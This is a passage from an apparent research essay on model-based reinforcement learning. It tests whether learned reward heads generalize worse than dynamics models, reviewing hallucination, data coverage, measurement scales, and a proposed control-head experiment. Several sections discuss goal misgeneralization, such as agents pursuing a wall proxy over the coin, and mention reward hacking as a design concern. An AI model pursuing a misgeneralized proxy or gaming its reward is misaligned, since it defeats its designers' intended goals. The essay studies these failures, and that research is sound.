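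Hansen and Wang then changed the data. Atari games filled a large share of the frames because their episodes are long, so they continued training with every task sampled equally often. All three kinds of warning signal fell and the predicted videos became more accurate. Next they adapted the model to the ten tasks it had never seen, using 50 recorded trajectories per task. Only the source of the trajectories varied. The scores below come from planning with the adapted model and run from 0 to 1:

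| Source of the trajectories | Score on the unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Seeking out states where the model seemed likely to hallucinate | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 0.390 |

An agent that acted at random scored 0.118. Fifty uninformative trajectories left the model worse at planning than none, while 50 good ones helped a lot. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the small differences mean little. Planning also relies on more than the dynamics model, and much of the repair was to perception. Adapting the dynamics model on random-action data without changing the encoder and decoder still left the predicted videos much worse than a frozen copy of the last frame.

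They conclude that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem. The improvements from changing the data are stronger evidence for this than the maps alone, though only for simulated tasks and one model size. As in Nam and colleagues' contact tasks, predictions failed in rarely visited states even though the same laws held there.

### What a policy leaves out of its own data

An agent's policy determines which data it collects, so gaps in coverage aren't random. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Dreamer 3 on 31 tasks. In a maze where a point had to reach a marked goal, an agent trained only for the task kept to a few routes and left much of the maze unvisited. Agents that also got a reward for exploring covered the maze far more evenly.

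Chen and colleagues then trained new agents on the first agents' recordings, without letting them act. These often did worse, even though they had the same data. Small differences led them to new behaviour, which took them into states the recordings didn't cover, where the model's predictions were poor and the next action was worse still. Recordings from the later, more expert half of training made this worse. Letting the new agents collect about 10% of the data themselves largely restored their performance. (Their measure of model error adds up errors in images, dynamics, rewards and episode endings, so it can't show which of these failed first.)

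Data collected by a policy that has learned to reach the reward has gaps for both the dynamics model and the reward head. It includes few unusual actions for the dynamics model to learn from, as in the expert recordings with which several of Nam and colleagues' planners failed. It also includes plenty of rewarded states but few similar-looking unrewarded ones, which the reward head needs. In the coin game, the reward head would need examples of a wall without a coin, and no training level has one.

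In robot tasks, near misses can look like successes. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a robot policy and a video model that improve each other in turns. Training the video model without recordings of near misses lowered its accuracy at predicting outcomes to 60% and 66% on two simulated tasks and 54% on a real one.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found the same weakness in robot models that other groups had already released. One of them, Cosmos Policy, predicts both a video of what will happen and a value for how well it will go. Given actions that were bound to fail, such as letting go of an object too early, it often predicted success. Xu and colleagues made training examples by altering successful recordings partway through, running the altered actions to see what happened, and keeping both the failures and the surviving successes. They then trained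 the model further, with and without the new examples, and tested it on 231 new failures of the same general kinds:

| Failing attempts predicted to look like successes | Without the new examples | With the new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value prediction | 72.7% | 28.1% |
| Video prediction | 55.8% | 45.0% |

The value prediction looked like the weaker part before the new examples, and the video looked weaker afterwards. The two percentages use different criteria (a value above 0.5, and a final image closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure), so neither row proves that one part was better. But if 822 extra recordings can reverse the apparent order, a single measurement of that order is weak evidence about values and world knowledge in general.

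The kind of example mattered as well as the number. In a separate comparison, training with 140 altered recordings that failed produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing actions, while training with 140 ordinary failures by the robot's own policy produced a gap of 0.014. The successful examples and length of training were the same in both cases. Lower optimism alone would have been a poor test, because a model can achieve it by predicting that everything will fail. On one set of tasks, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failing attempts, but it also predicted failure for over 99% of successful ones.

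### Three causes of the same failure

A reward head that fails in a new level may have had too few labels, may be facing states that the data never visited, or may have learned from labels that fit two objectives. All three produce a wrong number, but they differ in where else the head goes wrong and in what would help:

| Cause | In training levels | In new levels | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
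| Too few labels | Misses many rewards | Misses many rewards | More rewarded steps, or more weight on them |
| States never visited | Accurate | Erratic in those states | Visits to those states |
| Labels that fit two objectives | Accurate | Consistent with the wrong objective | Levels where the objectives disagree |

Dreamer 3's missed rewards in Crafter mostly belong in the top row. The middle row includes the reward head that outputs random numbers when the coin game has unfamiliar scenery, and most of the hallucinations Hansen and Wang report, which have nothing to do with reward. The reward head that predicts 10 for a wall with no coin belongs in the bottom row. Training on ten million more levels with the coin at the wall wouldn't change that prediction, whereas randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels was enough to redirect most of Langosco and colleagues' agents toward the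 coin.

The last two causes overlap, since labels can fit two objectives only if the data includes no state where the objectives differ. In the ambiguous case, unlike the other two, the head still responds sensibly to things it recognizes. It has learned a usable but wrong rule, as the selection claim predicts. The other two causes would affect a predictor of almost anything, including a control head trained on an arbitrary fact with equally rare labels.

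The likelihood ratio makes the consequence plain. Suppose the reward head saw one non-zero label per 1,000 steps. It might have a 95% chance of failing first if objectives generalize worse than world knowledge, and a 90% chance if they don't. The ratio is then about 1.06, and the failure should hardly change anyone's mind. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

### The reply that sparse rewards are normal

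Someone who accepts all of this can still object that a comparison with equal data would describe a situation that rarely occurs, because real training gives an agent far more evidence about the world than about its goal. Scarce labels may be the reason goals fail first, but goals would still fail first in practice.

Model-based agents often have less data for learning rewards than for learning how the world behaves. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) starts from the observation that agents learning multi-step tasks often get a reward only at the end. Hansen and Wang's survey of existing datasets lists four robot collections. Three record actions but no rewards, and the fourth records only whether each attempt succeeded. Two large collections of gameplay video also lack reward labels. Dreamer 4's phased training is designed for this shortage of reward labels.

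Designers also sometimes prefer sparse rewards. *AirDreamer* (2026), a system for flying drones, relies mainly on two rewards given at the end of a flight, with small additional rewards for things like progress. One stated reason is to avoid reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. A drone rewarded mostly for getting closer to its target might fail to take a necessary detour. Developers therefore can't always get a denser signal for the same goal. A reward for progress supplies a label at every step, but it is a proxy, so a reward head that learned it perfectly would have learned something slightly different from what the designer wanted.

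I think the reply succeeds as a defence of the practical claim that, in agents trained by current methods, the parts that represent reward are often less reliable than you would expect from the amount of training. Engineers can use this finding whatever the cause. Possible remedies include collecting near misses, giving rare rewards more weight and having agents explore away from their usual routes.

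Premise 4 is a different claim, about learned objectives as such. It implies that a gap would remain even if the reward head had as many informative labels as the dynamics model and equally good coverage. Failures caused by scarce labels aren't evidence for this, because a head trained to predict rare weather would also be unreliable if its labels were scarce. If scarcity explains the gap, developers could narrow it by paying for better labels, and it might widen as unlabelled video becomes cheaper. If objectives are inherently harder to generalize, part of the gap would remain however much labelling was done.

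## How to tell which component failed first

Even if every part of an agent had equally good training data, premise 3 would still face a measurement problem. Researchers usually measure a dynamics model's error in pixels or in the units of the agent's internal state, and a reward head's error in units of reward. To say that one part failed first, they have to put the two errors on a common scale and decide how large an error counts as failure, and either choice can reverse the order.

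### Two orders from the same errors

Suppose a tester has five sets of coin-game levels, each less like the training levels than the one before. Touching a coin gives 10 points and doesn't end the episode. This happens about once in 50 steps, so the reward has a variance of 1.96. The character's position has a standard deviation of 20 pixels, which is a variance of 400. The tester records the average squared error of each prediction, then divides it by the variance of the quantity predicted:

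| Level set | Position error (squared pixels) | Reward error (squared points) | Position error ÷ variance | Reward error ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 120 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 600 | 1.8 | 1.50 | 0.92 |

Which component fails first depends on the error threshold. If failure means a squared error above 1, the dynamics model fails in set 2 and the reward head in set 3. If it means an error above half the variance, the reward head fails in set 3 and the dynamics model not until set 5. If it means an error above the full variance, which is the error of always predicting the average, the dynamics model fails in set 5 and the reward head never does.

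The raw comparison is the easiest to dismiss because its result depends on the units. If the tester measured position in widths of a 64-pixel screen, the squared position errors would shrink by a factor of 4,096 and the dynamics model would never count as having failed. Errors measured in the model's internal states have the same problem, because the encoder sets their scale. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which removing the training term that keeps LeWorldModel's internal states spread out made them collapse, so that different situations had nearly the same internal state. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the agent succeeded less often on every task.

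### Three common scales

#### Variance explained

The fraction of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the target}}$$

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. In set 5 the reward head scores 0.08 and the dynamics model −0.5. The score doesn't depend on units, but it does depend on how varied the test data are. If coins became ten times rarer, the variance of the reward would drop to about 0.2. A reward head whose squared error stayed at 0.1 would then explain 50% of the variance instead of 95%.

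Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, apply the measure to internal states. They run the dynamics model forward along recorded actions and compare the predicted states with the encodings of what followed. They warn that a collapsed encoder can score well because its states are easy to predict, so they also train separate networks to recover physical quantities, such as positions and velocities, from the states. These networks usually recovered positions accurately, but were less accurate for velocities.

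#### A trivial baseline

A tester can instead measure how much better a component does than a rule that needs no learning, such as predicting that nothing moves. If the character moves 3 pixels per step, this rule has a squared error of 9. A dynamics model with a squared error of 4.5 removes only half of that error, although it explains almost 99% of the variance in position.

The result depends on which rule the tester picks. In the example, always predicting a reward of zero gives a squared error of 2. Repeating the last reward gives an error of 4, because it is wrong both when a coin's reward arrives and on the step after. The reward head in set 5, with an error of 1.8, improves on the first rule by 10% and on the second by 55%. There is no obvious way to choose a reward rule exactly as hard to beat as "nothing moves" is for positions.

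#### The return of the plan

The third option is to measure how much reward the agent loses because of each error. This puts errors in both parts in the same unit and ignores those that don't affect behaviour. However, a low return can have causes outside both parts. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, examined 20 failures by a planner using DINO-WM on Push-T tasks. In 17 of them, the planner's own scoring rule preferred a known solution to all 900 recorded candidate plans. The search had apparently never tried a good plan, so blaming the dynamics or the objective would have been a mistake. Replacing a part with a perfect one doesn't avoid this problem, since *IMWM* (2026) reports that planning barely improved when the real environment replaced the learned dynamics model.

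An agent can also earn a high return despite a faulty component. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that Dreamer 3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards on simple control tasks even though their predicted states were already inaccurate a few steps ahead. They suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for the dynamics model's errors. The test data may also explain part of the gap between reward and prediction accuracy, because the researchers collected it with random actions to cover many states, including some that a trained agent would seldom visit.

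### Accurate predictions and bad plans

The first two scales average over all of a model's predictions, but whether a plan works may depend on only a small part of them. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Designers train a dynamics model to predict well, then use it to collect reward, but better prediction doesn't always lead to more reward.

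Lambert and colleagues took a trained dynamics model for balancing a pole on a cart, which gave a return of 176 when used for planning. They adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the return as low as possible without making the predictions worse. The return fell to 98, while the model's score for predicting the next state rose slightly. The planned actions changed noticeably at only one point in the episode. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often training produces such models. But they also compared 1,000 ordinary models of the same task and found no clear relation between return and accuracy across the whole state space.

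Later work has often found this mismatch, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys a family of remedies. *World-in-World* (2025) reports that realistic-looking predictions don't guarantee success at a task, and that controllability matters more. In *ATM* (2026), the best predictor of planning performance was how well the agent's action could be inferred from the encoded states before and after it. Prediction loss was a much worse predictor. Nam and colleagues' Avoid-T test, where planning collapsed after a 1.4-fold rise in prediction error, fits this pattern.

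Min and colleagues offer part of an explanation. A planner compares several action sequences from the same starting state, so some of the prediction error is common to all of them. Let $p_j$ be the predicted final state for sequence $j$, $z_j$ the encoding of the real one, and a bar the average over all $K$ sequences. The squared error then splits exactly:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2$$

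The first term is the shared error. In the coin game, a model that draws the whole scene five pixels too far left for every plan has a large shared error but may still rank the plans correctly. The second term measures mistakes about how the plans differ, such as which jump reaches the coin. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so correcting the larger term is sometimes more effective.

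A dynamics model can even predict most of an action's effect correctly but get the part that earns reward wrong. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three trained copies of LeWorldModel on a simulated running "cheetah", where the task depends on torso speed. The predicted change in the internal state pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 would be perfect). But the component of that change that represented torso speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been. Its $R^2$ was between −6.3 and −3.4, much worse than predicting no effect.

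Vakalis also compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task, and the order of failure was the reverse of premise 1. The error in predicted reward stayed between 0.03 and 0.09, while the error in predicting task-related quantities grew and the return fell. The largest model had one of the smallest reward errors and the largest dynamics error, and its return collapsed. The comparison was small, covered one task, and varied the size of the model rather than how unfamiliar the situation was. The dynamics measure also includes anything the encoder failed to record. Still, the comparison shows that a reward head can be accurate while the dynamics model fails badly.

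### Errors that reach the reward head from elsewhere

During planning, the reward head's input comes from the encoder and then from repeated use of the dynamics model, so a mistake in either can produce a wrong reward. Let $z$ be the encoding of the real state after some actions, $\hat z$ the state the dynamics model predicts for the same actions, and $r$ the real reward. Then

$$\hat r(\hat z) - r = \underbrace{\hat r(\hat z) - \hat r(z)}_{\text{inherited from the dynamics}} + \underbrace{\hat r(z) - r}_{\text{present on real states}}$$

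In the coin game, suppose the dynamics model places the character three pixels too low, so that it passes just under a coin it would really have touched. The squared position error is 9, about 2% of the variance. The reward head correctly predicts 0 for the state it receives, but the true reward is 10. On almost any scale, the reward head would seem to have failed and the dynamics model to have done well, even though the dynamics model caused the error. Errors in the dynamics model can make a value head's predictions wrong in the same way.

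#### A robot that learned its own reward

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) measured the inherited part on a real robot arm that learned to push a block. The robot received no rewards. Its reward head learned to give higher scores to what happened in recordings of people operating the arm than to what happened in the robot's own attempts. The encoder and dynamics model trained separately, only on predicting the next internal state.

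The researchers took 99 episodes that the robot had recorded after the version under test. They ran the dynamics model forward along the actions the robot had taken and used the reward head to score each predicted state. The error was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode at one step ahead and 43% at seven steps, which was the planner's full horizon and less than a second of real time.

Han and colleagues compared the reward head's scores on predicted states with the same head's scores on the real camera images. The second term of the equation therefore plays no part, and the 43% doesn't measure whether the head had learned the right goal. The error grows because the predicted states drift away from the real ones, not because the reward head is getting worse. The reward head still affects how much a given drift matters, since a head whose output changes sharply between similar states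 will magnify it.

Their other checks show how easily a reward measurement can mislead. Early in training, repeating the last reward gave better predictions than the model beyond one step ahead, although the model later became more accurate. They also compared each episode's average predicted reward with how close the block ended up to its goal. The correlation was strong, but 20 untrained reward heads had correlations of similar size, though not always in the right direction. Only the consistently correct direction of the trained model's correlation was evidence of learning.

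#### An order that depends on the input

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, trained the same kind of head on two versions of LeWorldModel to estimate how many steps separate a state from a goal. The task was to move through a doorway between two rooms. The table gives the average error in video frames:

| Dynamics model | Head's error on real states | Head's error on predicted states |
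|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12.47 | 12.86 |
| Less accurate | 10.37 | 18.04 |

The head attached to the less accurate dynamics model was the better of the two on real states but clearly worse on predicted states. Training that head on both real and predicted states reduced its errors to 7.37 and 8.21. Singh tested one environment with one training run per version, so the sizes of these effects may differ in other environments or runs.

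### Giving the reward head true states

The equation suggests how to separate the sources. A tester can run the same reward head on different inputs and compare its output with different references:

| Input to the reward head | Reference | Parts that can contribute to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | Real reward | Dynamics model, encoder, reward head |
| Encoded real image | Real reward | Encoder, reward head |
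| Predicted state | Same head on the encoded real image | Dynamics model, magnified or reduced by the head |

Jia and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on Meta-World. They scored plans with a fixed rule, based on distance from a goal image, instead of a learned reward head. The rule gave a randomly chosen success a better score than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time when it was applied to the images the robot actually reached. When it was applied to predicted outcomes, it did so 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A tester who saw only the second figure would have blamed the scoring rule instead of the predictions.

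Min and colleagues found that the encoder or the distance rule can also be at fault. For LeWorldModel, scoring plans on real instead of predicted outcomes raised the correlation between a plan's score and its true quality from 0.46 to 0.98 on a simulated arm-reaching task, and from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T. On a cube task, the correlation stayed near zero, so better predictions wouldn't have helped. The encoder or the distance rule was already inadequate on real images.

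The encoder may have left out the coin, though, so an encoded image isn't quite a true state. To check, the tester can train a small extra network, called a probe, to locate the coin from the internal state. If the probe succeeds, the information was there and the reward head didn't use it properly. But a probe trained on levels with coins in many places had examples that the reward head didn't have, so its success doesn't show that the head could have learned the same thing. The tester could instead train a new reward head directly on the simulator's coordinates. That removes the encoder, but the new head might learn to favour the coin even though the original favoured the wall.

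If the probe finds no coin, the encoder is the immediate cause, but it may have failed because of how the agent learned about reward. In a simulated version of their block-pushing task, Han and colleagues let the reward and value losses shape the encoder, as TD-MPC2 does, and the internal states collapsed for part of training in four of five runs. During a collapse, the reward head could no longer distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own attempts. The reward and value losses had caused the encoder to fail, so locating the failure there doesn't settle whether to blame knowledge or the objective. The same is true of the coin that plain MuZero might drop from its imagined states.

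Testing a reward function on true states also doesn't show how it should score a predicted state that could never occur. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studies a game in which a ship shoots at targets and the shape of each explosion shows how many points the player earned. One dynamics model was too limited to draw the explosions correctly. A reward function written from the rules of the game found no valid explosion in the garbled images, so it missed the points and the planner failed. Talvitie then trained a reward head on the garbled images, paired with the rewards the real game gave after the same actions, and planning worked about as well as with a perfect model. On real screens, the hand-written function would have scored at least as well as the trained one, even though it was useless to an agent with that dynamics model.

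## What a discriminating experiment would measure

Tracing a wrong reward prediction to the reward head doesn't show whether rewards are unusually hard to predict in new situations. A head trained to predict a fact unrelated to reward, such as whether a lamp is on, might have failed just as early. To find out, a tester needs to train heads that predict such facts alongside the reward head and expose them all to the same changes. Nobody seems to have run this comparison, though published work has tried several parts of the experiment proposed here.

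### What each claim predicts

The slogan that capabilities generalize further than alignment covers four claims, and the same result can support one and count against another. In the table, a control head predicts an arbitrary fact unrelated to reward, and is trained on the same states and the same number of labels as the reward head.

| Reading | Prediction | Opposing prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
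| Range: accurate beliefs keep working in more situations than good goals do | The reward head fails at a milder shift than the control heads, even when training settled what earns reward | The reward head lasts as long as the control heads, or longer | Accuracy of every head, with fixed weights, as the shift gets stronger |
| Selection: training produces general competence but not the intended goal | When the data fit both a fact and its proxy, the reward head learns the proxy more often than control heads do, and the agent pursues it competently | All heads learn their proxies equally often, or the agent just becomes incompetent | Predictions and choices in levels that separate each fact from its proxy |
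| Correction: experience corrects beliefs but not goals | If the agent keeps learning without reward labels, its dynamics model recovers and its reward head doesn't | The reward head recovers too, or control heads without labels also stay wrong | Each part's error before the shift, just after it, and during further learning |
| Pressure: strong optimization breaks goals but not beliefs | As the planner compares more plans, reward-head errors inflate the winning plan's score more than dynamics errors do | Both kinds of error inflate it equally | Predicted minus actual return with 10 and 1,000 candidate plans, replacing one part at a time with the true rules |

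The range and selection claims need different training data. The range claim is about good goals, so a fair test has to use levels with coins in many places, which show what earns reward. The selection claim is about what a network learns when the levels leave the source of reward ambiguous. An experiment with such levels can show whether networks resolve the same ambiguity worse for rewards than for other facts, but not how often real training leaves a goal unsettled, because the experimenter decides how ambiguous the levels are.

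### Control heads

The idea has a precedent in research on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts a word's part of speech has found that information in the model or has learned the task by itself. They gave every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on parts of speech and badly on random labels is better evidence about the model than one that does well on both.

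Random labels would not work for testing generalization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best way to predict them is to memorize each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. A control head trained on random labels would fail in every new level, and the reward head would look good by comparison. The control fact therefore has to follow a rule that still gives a right answer in new levels, as "the lamp is on" does.

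*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) tested a car-racing agent that planned with a learned world model and a reward model trained on human preferences. The agent still drove competitively when either the road or the grass changed colour, but did much worse when both changed. The paper attributes this to the reward model, which had probably learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. That is plausible, but the encoder and the dynamics model had also learned from tracks in the original colours, so they could also have caused the drop. A control head that predicted whether the road ahead bends left would have helped to separate these explanations. If it had failed too, the new colours had probably damaged the internal state that both heads use. The reward explanation would be much stronger if the control head had kept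 working.

### The proposed experiment

The setting is a version of the coin game in which touching a coin gives a reward but doesn't end the level. The levels also contain lamps that can be on or off and gates that can be open or shut.

1. Build levels in which the agent touches a coin, sees a lit lamp, or sees an open gate on about 2% of steps each. Give every fact a proxy. Coins are by the right-hand wall, lit lamps are next to trees, and open gates have red frames. Make one training set in which each fact always comes with its proxy, and another in which they come apart in a tenth of the levels.
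2. Record the play of an agent that seeks novelty and gets no reward for coins, lamps or gates, so that the recordings don't favour any of them. Train one encoder and one dynamics model on these recordings.
3. Attach a reward head and several control heads of the same size. Train them with the same loss on the same states, and block their gradients so that none of them changes the encoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) already uses a reward predictor of this kind, on top of a world model that learns from exploration.
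4. Check that all the heads are about equally accurate on fresh levels of the training kind. Without this check, rewards that a head misses even in training, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, would look like a failure to generalize. If one head does worse, change how large or distinct its object is and train again.
5. Repeat everything with the roles exchanged, so that lit lamps give the reward and touching a coin is a control fact.
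6. Let a planner use the reward head to choose actions, then test the agents under each of the shifts below.

The exchange in step 5 matters because, up to that point, the reward head is just one more predictor. If coins are harder to recognize than lamps in new levels, the coin head will fail first in both versions, whichever fact earns the reward. Averaged over the two versions, reward heads and control heads should therefore differ only by chance.

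The first five steps are therefore a baseline. The experiment becomes informative when it restores the roles that reward has in a real agent. The planner starts to use the reward head, the agent collects new data while seeking reward, and the reward loss starts to shape the encoder. Adding these one at a time would show which, if any, makes a fact generalize worse once it becomes the reward. Data collection is a likely candidate, since an agent that seeks coins will see many coins and few near misses. A gap that appeared at that step would be a real effect of having an objective, but better data coverage could remove it.

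The reward rule stays the same throughout each version, unlike in Walker and colleagues' transfer experiment.

### Shifts applied separately

An agent's failure under one kind of shift is weak evidence of how it will perform under other kinds. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* traces shifts to five sources: where the agent starts, what it observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and what earns reward. It argues that researchers who claim robustness should name the sources they tested. The proposed experiment uses four shifts, each at several strengths.

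The first condition changes only appearance, such as colours and backgrounds. Control heads are most useful here, because all the heads depend on one encoder. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained TD-MPC2 on clean images and tested it on seven kinds of visual distraction. According to the paper, an unfamiliar image first produces an unfamiliar internal state, and the dynamics model then enlarges the error at every predicted step. Its method trains the model to predict the same states from lightly and heavily altered images. This raised the mean return on six simulated-body tasks from 599 to 778 without adding any information about reward. A reward head's failure on the distracting images would therefore have been weak evidence that the reward head itself was at fault.

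*stable-worldmodel* (2026) is a software platform for such tests. It lets researchers vary colour, shape, size and background separately, which would make it easier to set the strength of each change. Most of the models its developers tried planned much less successfully after even mild visual changes.

The second shift changes the physics, for instance by shortening every jump. Coins and lamps look the same and the reward rule hasn't changed, so the heads should stay accurate on real images of familiar scenes. If they fail only on predicted states, the error comes from the dynamics model.

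The third uses rare combinations of familiar things, such as a coin that the character reaches while falling. The lamps and gates have to appear in equally rare combinations, or the test will be harder for the reward head than for the controls.

The fourth separates each fact from its proxy by moving coins away from the wall and lit lamps away from trees. Some of these levels would reveal a fault in the reward head but not in the agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. If a coin blocks the only corridor to the wall, an agent whose goal is the wall will touch the coin on the way. Its reward head may wrongly predict 0 for the coin and 10 for the wall, while its behaviour is perfect. To test the agent's choices, the experiment needs other levels, with the coin and the wall in opposite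 directions.

### Scores for heads, values and choices

The facts occur equally often in training, and the test levels can preserve this balance, so the fraction of variance explained is a reasonable common scale for all the heads. The tester can also use the control heads to measure the dynamics model on this scale, by running the model forward, applying the lamp head to the predicted state, and comparing the result with the same head's output on the real image. The drop in accuracy measures how much information about lamps the dynamics model has lost, in the same units as the errors about reward.

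Value heads need controls too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes general value functions, which replace the reward with any signal $c$ the agent can observe:

$$V_c^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

If $c$ is the reward, this is the ordinary value. If $c$ is 1 whenever a lamp is on, it is the discounted number of future steps with a lit lamp. The value heads for lamps and coins both have to predict the same agent's movements through the same levels, and both learn from their own later estimates. The tester can split each head's errors into errors about visits and errors about weights. If the visit errors are similar and only the coin's weights are wrong, the failure is at least confined to what the agent has learned about reward. If both heads fail because the agent misjudges where it will go, the objective is not the cause.

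The agent's choices need a separate test, because a head can make accurate predictions and still be useless for choosing actions. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) examined the value head of a robot model after further training on the robot's own attempts. The head predicted well which states would lead to success, scoring 0.87 to 0.90 where guessing scores 0.5. But its rankings of several possible actions from the same state were almost unrelated to how those actions turned out, with correlations no larger than 0.05.

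A suitable test of an agent's choices would put a coin at one end of a level and a bare wall at the other, then record which the agent reaches first, much as Brown and Young did with pairs of objects. The tester should also count the episodes in which the agent reaches neither, and score every episode twice, once with the real rewards and once as if the wall gave the reward. A low score for coins and a high score for walls would indicate goal misgeneralization, while low scores for both would suggest lost competence.

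### Recovery without reward labels

Testing the correction claim requires a different procedure, because a frozen network can't correct anything. After the shift, the agent keeps acting and learning in the new environment but gets no information about what earns reward. The tester measures which parts of it recover.

In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did part of this with LeWorldModel. They trained it in four simulated environments and fitted a reward head to scores recorded there. They then changed the physics in eight ways, for example by rotating the effect of the agent's actions or delaying them. The dynamics model kept learning from what it observed, while the encoder and the reward head stayed frozen. After 500 episodes, the dynamics model's prediction error had fallen by 83% on average. The average planning score rose from 0.267 with the frozen model to a peak of 0.678.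 A model-free agent that did receive the true rewards scored lower on all eight shifts.

These results support half of the correction claim, since the dynamics model recovered without reward labels. But they count against the range claim for this kind of shift, because the dynamics model failed when the physics changed, while the old reward head still worked well enough for planning to succeed once the predictions improved. The experiment can't show whether a faulty reward head would have recovered, because the task and its appearance never changed and the head never learned anything new.

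Keeping what the model learned from one episode to the next was important. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method of *AdaJEPA* (2026), which also updates a world model during planning without reward labels but starts over in each episode. This version did worse on every shift. In a recovery test that lasted only one episode, beliefs might therefore appear not to recover either.

In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tried a similar approach with Dreamer 3, with less stable results. They simulated a rover with a locked wheel, a spacecraft with three dead thrusters, and a robot arm with a bent screwdriver. They froze the encoder and the reward head, updated the dynamics model for an hour of simulated time, and retrained the policy on imagined trajectories. The agents recovered part of their performance, but it then became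 erratic and declined, particularly on the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. Agents that received the true rewards recovered much more fully.

Continued learning probably changed the internal state until the frozen reward head no longer fitted it, as Orsula and colleagues suggest, even though the result looks like knowledge recovering while the objective fails. Dreamer's design makes this likely because one of the reward head's two inputs is a running memory produced by the part of the network that was still learning. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the encoder uses only the image and the dynamics model learns to match the encoder's fixed outputs, so the meaning of the reward head's input is more stable. *WorldAgen* (2026), a robot system that adapts to new surroundings through free exploration, could have the same problem as Dreamer because it updates layers that its frozen policy head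 also uses.

Frozen control heads, such as the lamp head, would help explain why the reward head becomes less accurate. If both heads lost accuracy at the same rate, the changing internal state would explain both declines. If the lamp head stayed accurate, the reward head's decline would need another explanation.

The full test should also include shifts that make the reward head wrong. After the coins move away from the wall, the reward head will probably stay wrong because it gets no labels, but the lamp head will stay wrong for the same reason. A more informative version compares three groups of agents, which get no labels, labels for the control facts only, or labels for everything. If the reward head and the lamp head improve equally fast when given the same number of labels, the reward head is as correctable as the others, and the heads differ only in how many labels they normally get.

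After an appearance shift, by contrast, further training on unlabelled images might teach the encoder to represent recoloured coins as it represented the old ones, and the reward head would then recover without reward labels. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* proposes measures for whole agents, including performance before and after the shift, final performance, and recovery time. The tester can apply these measures to each part of the agent.

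### The evidence in numbers

All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. Let the thesis be premise 4, that learned objectives generalize worse than world knowledge, and suppose someone gives it a 50% chance. Their new probability after seeing a result is then

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{thesis})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{thesis}) + P(\text{result} \mid \text{not thesis})}$$

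In an ordinary agent, the reward head has few labels and poor coverage, so it would probably fail first even if the thesis were false. In a matched comparison it no longer has those disadvantages:

| Result | Probability if the thesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent: reward head fails first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Matched comparison: reward head fails before the control heads | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
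| Matched comparison: control heads fail as early or earlier | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 27% |

The matched experiment can greatly raise or lower someone's confidence in the thesis. If the control heads fail as early as the reward head, the failure isn't specific to objectives, and the thesis loses much of its support from component failures.

About eleven independent results from ordinary agents would provide as much evidence as one reward-first result from the matched comparison, because $1.125^{11}$ is about 3.7. But such results would rarely be independent. If all eleven agents had sparse rewards, that could explain every failure, and the later results would add very little evidence.

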